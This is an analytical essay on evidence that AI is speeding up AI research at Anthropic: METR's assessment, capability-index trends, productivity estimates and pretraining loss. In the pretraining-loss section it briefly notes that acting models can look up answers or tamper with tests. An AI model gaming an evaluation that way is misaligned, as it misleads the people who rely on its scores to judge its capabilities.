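METR examined such indicators itself between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff conducted some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

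Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or statistical method.

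METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest of them.

Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping its competitors speed up. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

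Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Even with full access, AECI would be an awkward criterion for validating coding scores. The index summarizes benchmark results, so if a coding benchmark rises with it, that shows only that the benchmark agrees with other benchmarks, which may share its faults. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that the link between well-specified tasks and broader real-world capability was uncertain.

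### One threshold and several verdicts

METR published the assessment on the same day as its review of Anthropic's August risk report, which found it plausible that the July models had already crossed what METR calls an early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it still thought the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

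Differences this small decide whether Anthropic has met the threshold, and they depend on how one analyzes the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares METR's estimate with an earlier one from an Anthropic system card. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had Claude replot METR's data with other trend lines.

| Analysis of AECI | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
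|---|---:|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Before adding the latest internal models (Mowshowitz) | about 1.7 |
| With a separate one-time jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.63 |

A one-time jump looks like acceleration at first. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and a larger model adds 6 points at once. After six months the total gain is 13.5 points, or 1.8 times the usual rate. After two years it is 36 points, or 1.2 times the usual rate. Mowshowitz thinks a jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could explain the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay's version combines a jump with a steeper slope. It also fits well and implies less than a doubling of the rate.

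Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing a straight line and a line with one break against smooth curves, such as quadratic and exponential growth. If the trend is a smooth curve, its rate changes continuously, so the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one depends on the dates chosen.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Another difficulty with the baseline, according to Brinsa, is that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025.

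*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, gives a rival explanation for the break. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that speedup. The similar break for Anthropic's models in late 2025 could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. In that case the doubling would be real, but AI assistance would not have caused it. METR's estimate of 80 percent contradicts this explanation, but the reasons for that estimate are redacted.

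That estimate also affects whether the threshold is met, because one of the threshold's two baselines is the rate of progress without significant help from AI. If AI caused 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied it by only 1.6. To reach a factor of two against this baseline, AECI would have to rise 2.7 times as fast as before.

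In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In its share prospectus in early November, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but in the later amendment it stated that it had met it.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

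Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example of an 81-fold year, if computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27 instead of the usual 3. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

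Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling that rate takes nine times the effective labor, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and makes a very uncertain guess of about ten times.

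This roughly matches informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement is weak evidence. The staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure would also change a lot with different weights for labor and compute.

A 12-fold gain is also hard to reconcile with a model that is useful mainly for coding. Even if AI made some of a researcher's tasks instantaneous, a 12-fold gain would require that the unaffected tasks had taken at most a twelfth of the original time. If coding had taken half the week, the gain could not exceed twofold. The poll answers may instead reflect new kinds of work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Someone who runs ten of these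 experiments may feel ten times as fast, even though they would once have skipped them because they expected less from them.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to infer researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa found that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if output grows with the cube root of code, eight times as much code doubles output.

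The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that code has not become wordier. Others at METR disagree with the inference. Chen and Stratton's data cast doubt on the assumption because firms that adopted agents wrote much more code without completing significantly more work. Anthropic differs from those firms, but its code count could also rise without a matching rise in output.

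### Tasks that call for judgment

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published new time horizons using tasks that were much longer than those in METR's earlier collection, and in some cases more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

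The original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months. The new pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, is about 11 percent faster on a logarithmic scale (4 ÷ 3.6), far less than the twofold acceleration at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and the chart covers several developers. METR also had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks. If its estimates were four times too high, the horizon would be two doublings too long, or about seven months of progress.

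The update also tested work that automated graders cannot easily check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short.

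These results show that a high coding score can leave out parts of AI research, such as designing an evaluation. That work requires deciding what is worth measuring before any test exists. Repair tasks don't assess this skill because someone has already made that decision. In Messick's terms, a coding score used to judge research ability underrepresents the construct.

If none of 10 designs is useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with about 6 percent if none of 50 is useful. Interpreting a count of zero also requires knowing how often METR's staff would find a colleague's proposal useful. Having staff rate proposals from people and models without knowing which were which would show whether the models were bad at this task or the standard was very high.

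Low scores on judgment tasks do not show that models' judgment is improving slowly. Models might be a year behind on these tasks but improving as fast as they are in coding, in which case coding scores would still track the trend. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may mostly improve skills that a program can grade, and judgment may be improving more slowly. Distinguishing these possibilities would require results from several generations of models on the same judgment tasks.

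AI with weak judgment could still speed up research, because a person can choose the experiment and leave the implementation to an agent. METR's account of Anthropic mainly describes that arrangement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". The judgment results are therefore better evidence against full automation than against acceleration.

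### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Pretraining loss avoids tasks and graders altogether. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on N tokens of new text is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 2, and means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

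OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of files from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss began falling faster in February 2026. It fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast.

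Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post. Perplexity has advantages over coding scores. A base model does not act, so it cannot look up an answer or tamper with a test, and a poor harness cannot lower its score. Perplexity scores also do not saturate at 100 percent.

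In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

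Two OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. With a slope of 0.1, a gain of 22 points would take a model from 50 to 90 percent on a benchmark. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, and a limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as equal.

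Losses on different texts are also not comparable, and other developers cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code, so a shared limit on loss would need a shared set of files that nobody trains on. Even OpenAI's own series could be subtly contaminated if newer models trained on later code from the same company, since that might make the older files easier for them to predict.

### Whether the two accelerations agree

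AECI and pretraining loss are very different measures, and both show faster progress from about the same time. However, they do not meet Campbell and Fiske's test for convergent evidence, which requires both methods to measure the same subjects. AECI was measured on Anthropic's models, and the sevenfold change in the pretraining results was measured on OpenAI's. The two companies could have accelerated for unrelated reasons.

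The timing adds little evidence that the two breaks are related. AECI's break falls in October 2025 and the loss curve's in February 2026. Two unrelated breaks placed at random within the same four years would fall within four months of each other about 16 percent of the time.

For OpenAI's models, loss breaks from its trend, but Epoch AI's index and METR's own index, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December 5 note in which METR researchers suggest a reason. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the newest ones gained less from long reasoning than their predecessors, a large improvement in pretraining could produce only an ordinary improvement in benchmark scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

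The loss curve also has an explanation that involves no help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly delayed catch-up, and the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out. gw is not certain of this explanation but treats it as the default unless another proves better.

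The two accelerations therefore only weakly support each other. A better test would compare loss and benchmark indices for each company's models, with each model dated by when staff first had access to it. Kaplan took a first step by publishing Anthropic's loss alongside its index. Agreement within both companies would be informative because the two measures can diverge, as they did for GPT-4o and o3.

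### Scales without equal units

A more basic objection to every trend in this debate is that nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Without equal steps, the claim that capabilities are improving twice as fast has no fixed meaning, even if everyone agrees on which model is better.

The effect on a measured acceleration is easy to state. If a function g converts an index C to another scale that keeps the models in the same order, the rate of progress on the new scale is

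g′(C) × (rate on the old scale)

and the ratio between two rates changes by a factor of g′(late)/g′(early). An acceleration of 1.9 vanishes if a point at the top of the scale is worth 0.53 of an earlier point. METR's alternative analyses show that this is a practical problem. By Brinsa's account, changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Relative to the main analysis, that is like making each later point worth between 0.58 and 1.5 earlier ones.

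Time horizons use familiar units, but equal multiples of human time are not equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would have appeared to improve suddenly as its time horizon passed from 2 to 30 minutes.

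Fithian's result also partly answers this objection. Researchers can estimate how uneven a scale is and correct for it, and the best recent models are well past the flat region. The doubling time also held up in ErnestScribbler's checks, though one possible bias remains untested. If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

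The best reply is to measure progress in a unit that does not depend on the benchmark's scale. The "effective scaleup" in Anthropic's policy suggests one, effective compute. In principle, a developer could train a series of models with an old method and increasing amounts of computing power, and record their scores. A new model's effective compute is the amount of computing power the old method would have needed to reach the same score. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes both scores alike, so effective compute stays the same. A doubled rate of progress then means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

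Directly matching one year of doubled progress with the old method would take a training run 81 times as large, so the developer would have to extrapolate from smaller runs. The result would also depend on the benchmark. A new method that mostly improves coding might raise scores on repair tasks as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, but raise scores on designing evaluations only as much as a threefold increase would. The developer would still have to decide which task better represents AI research.
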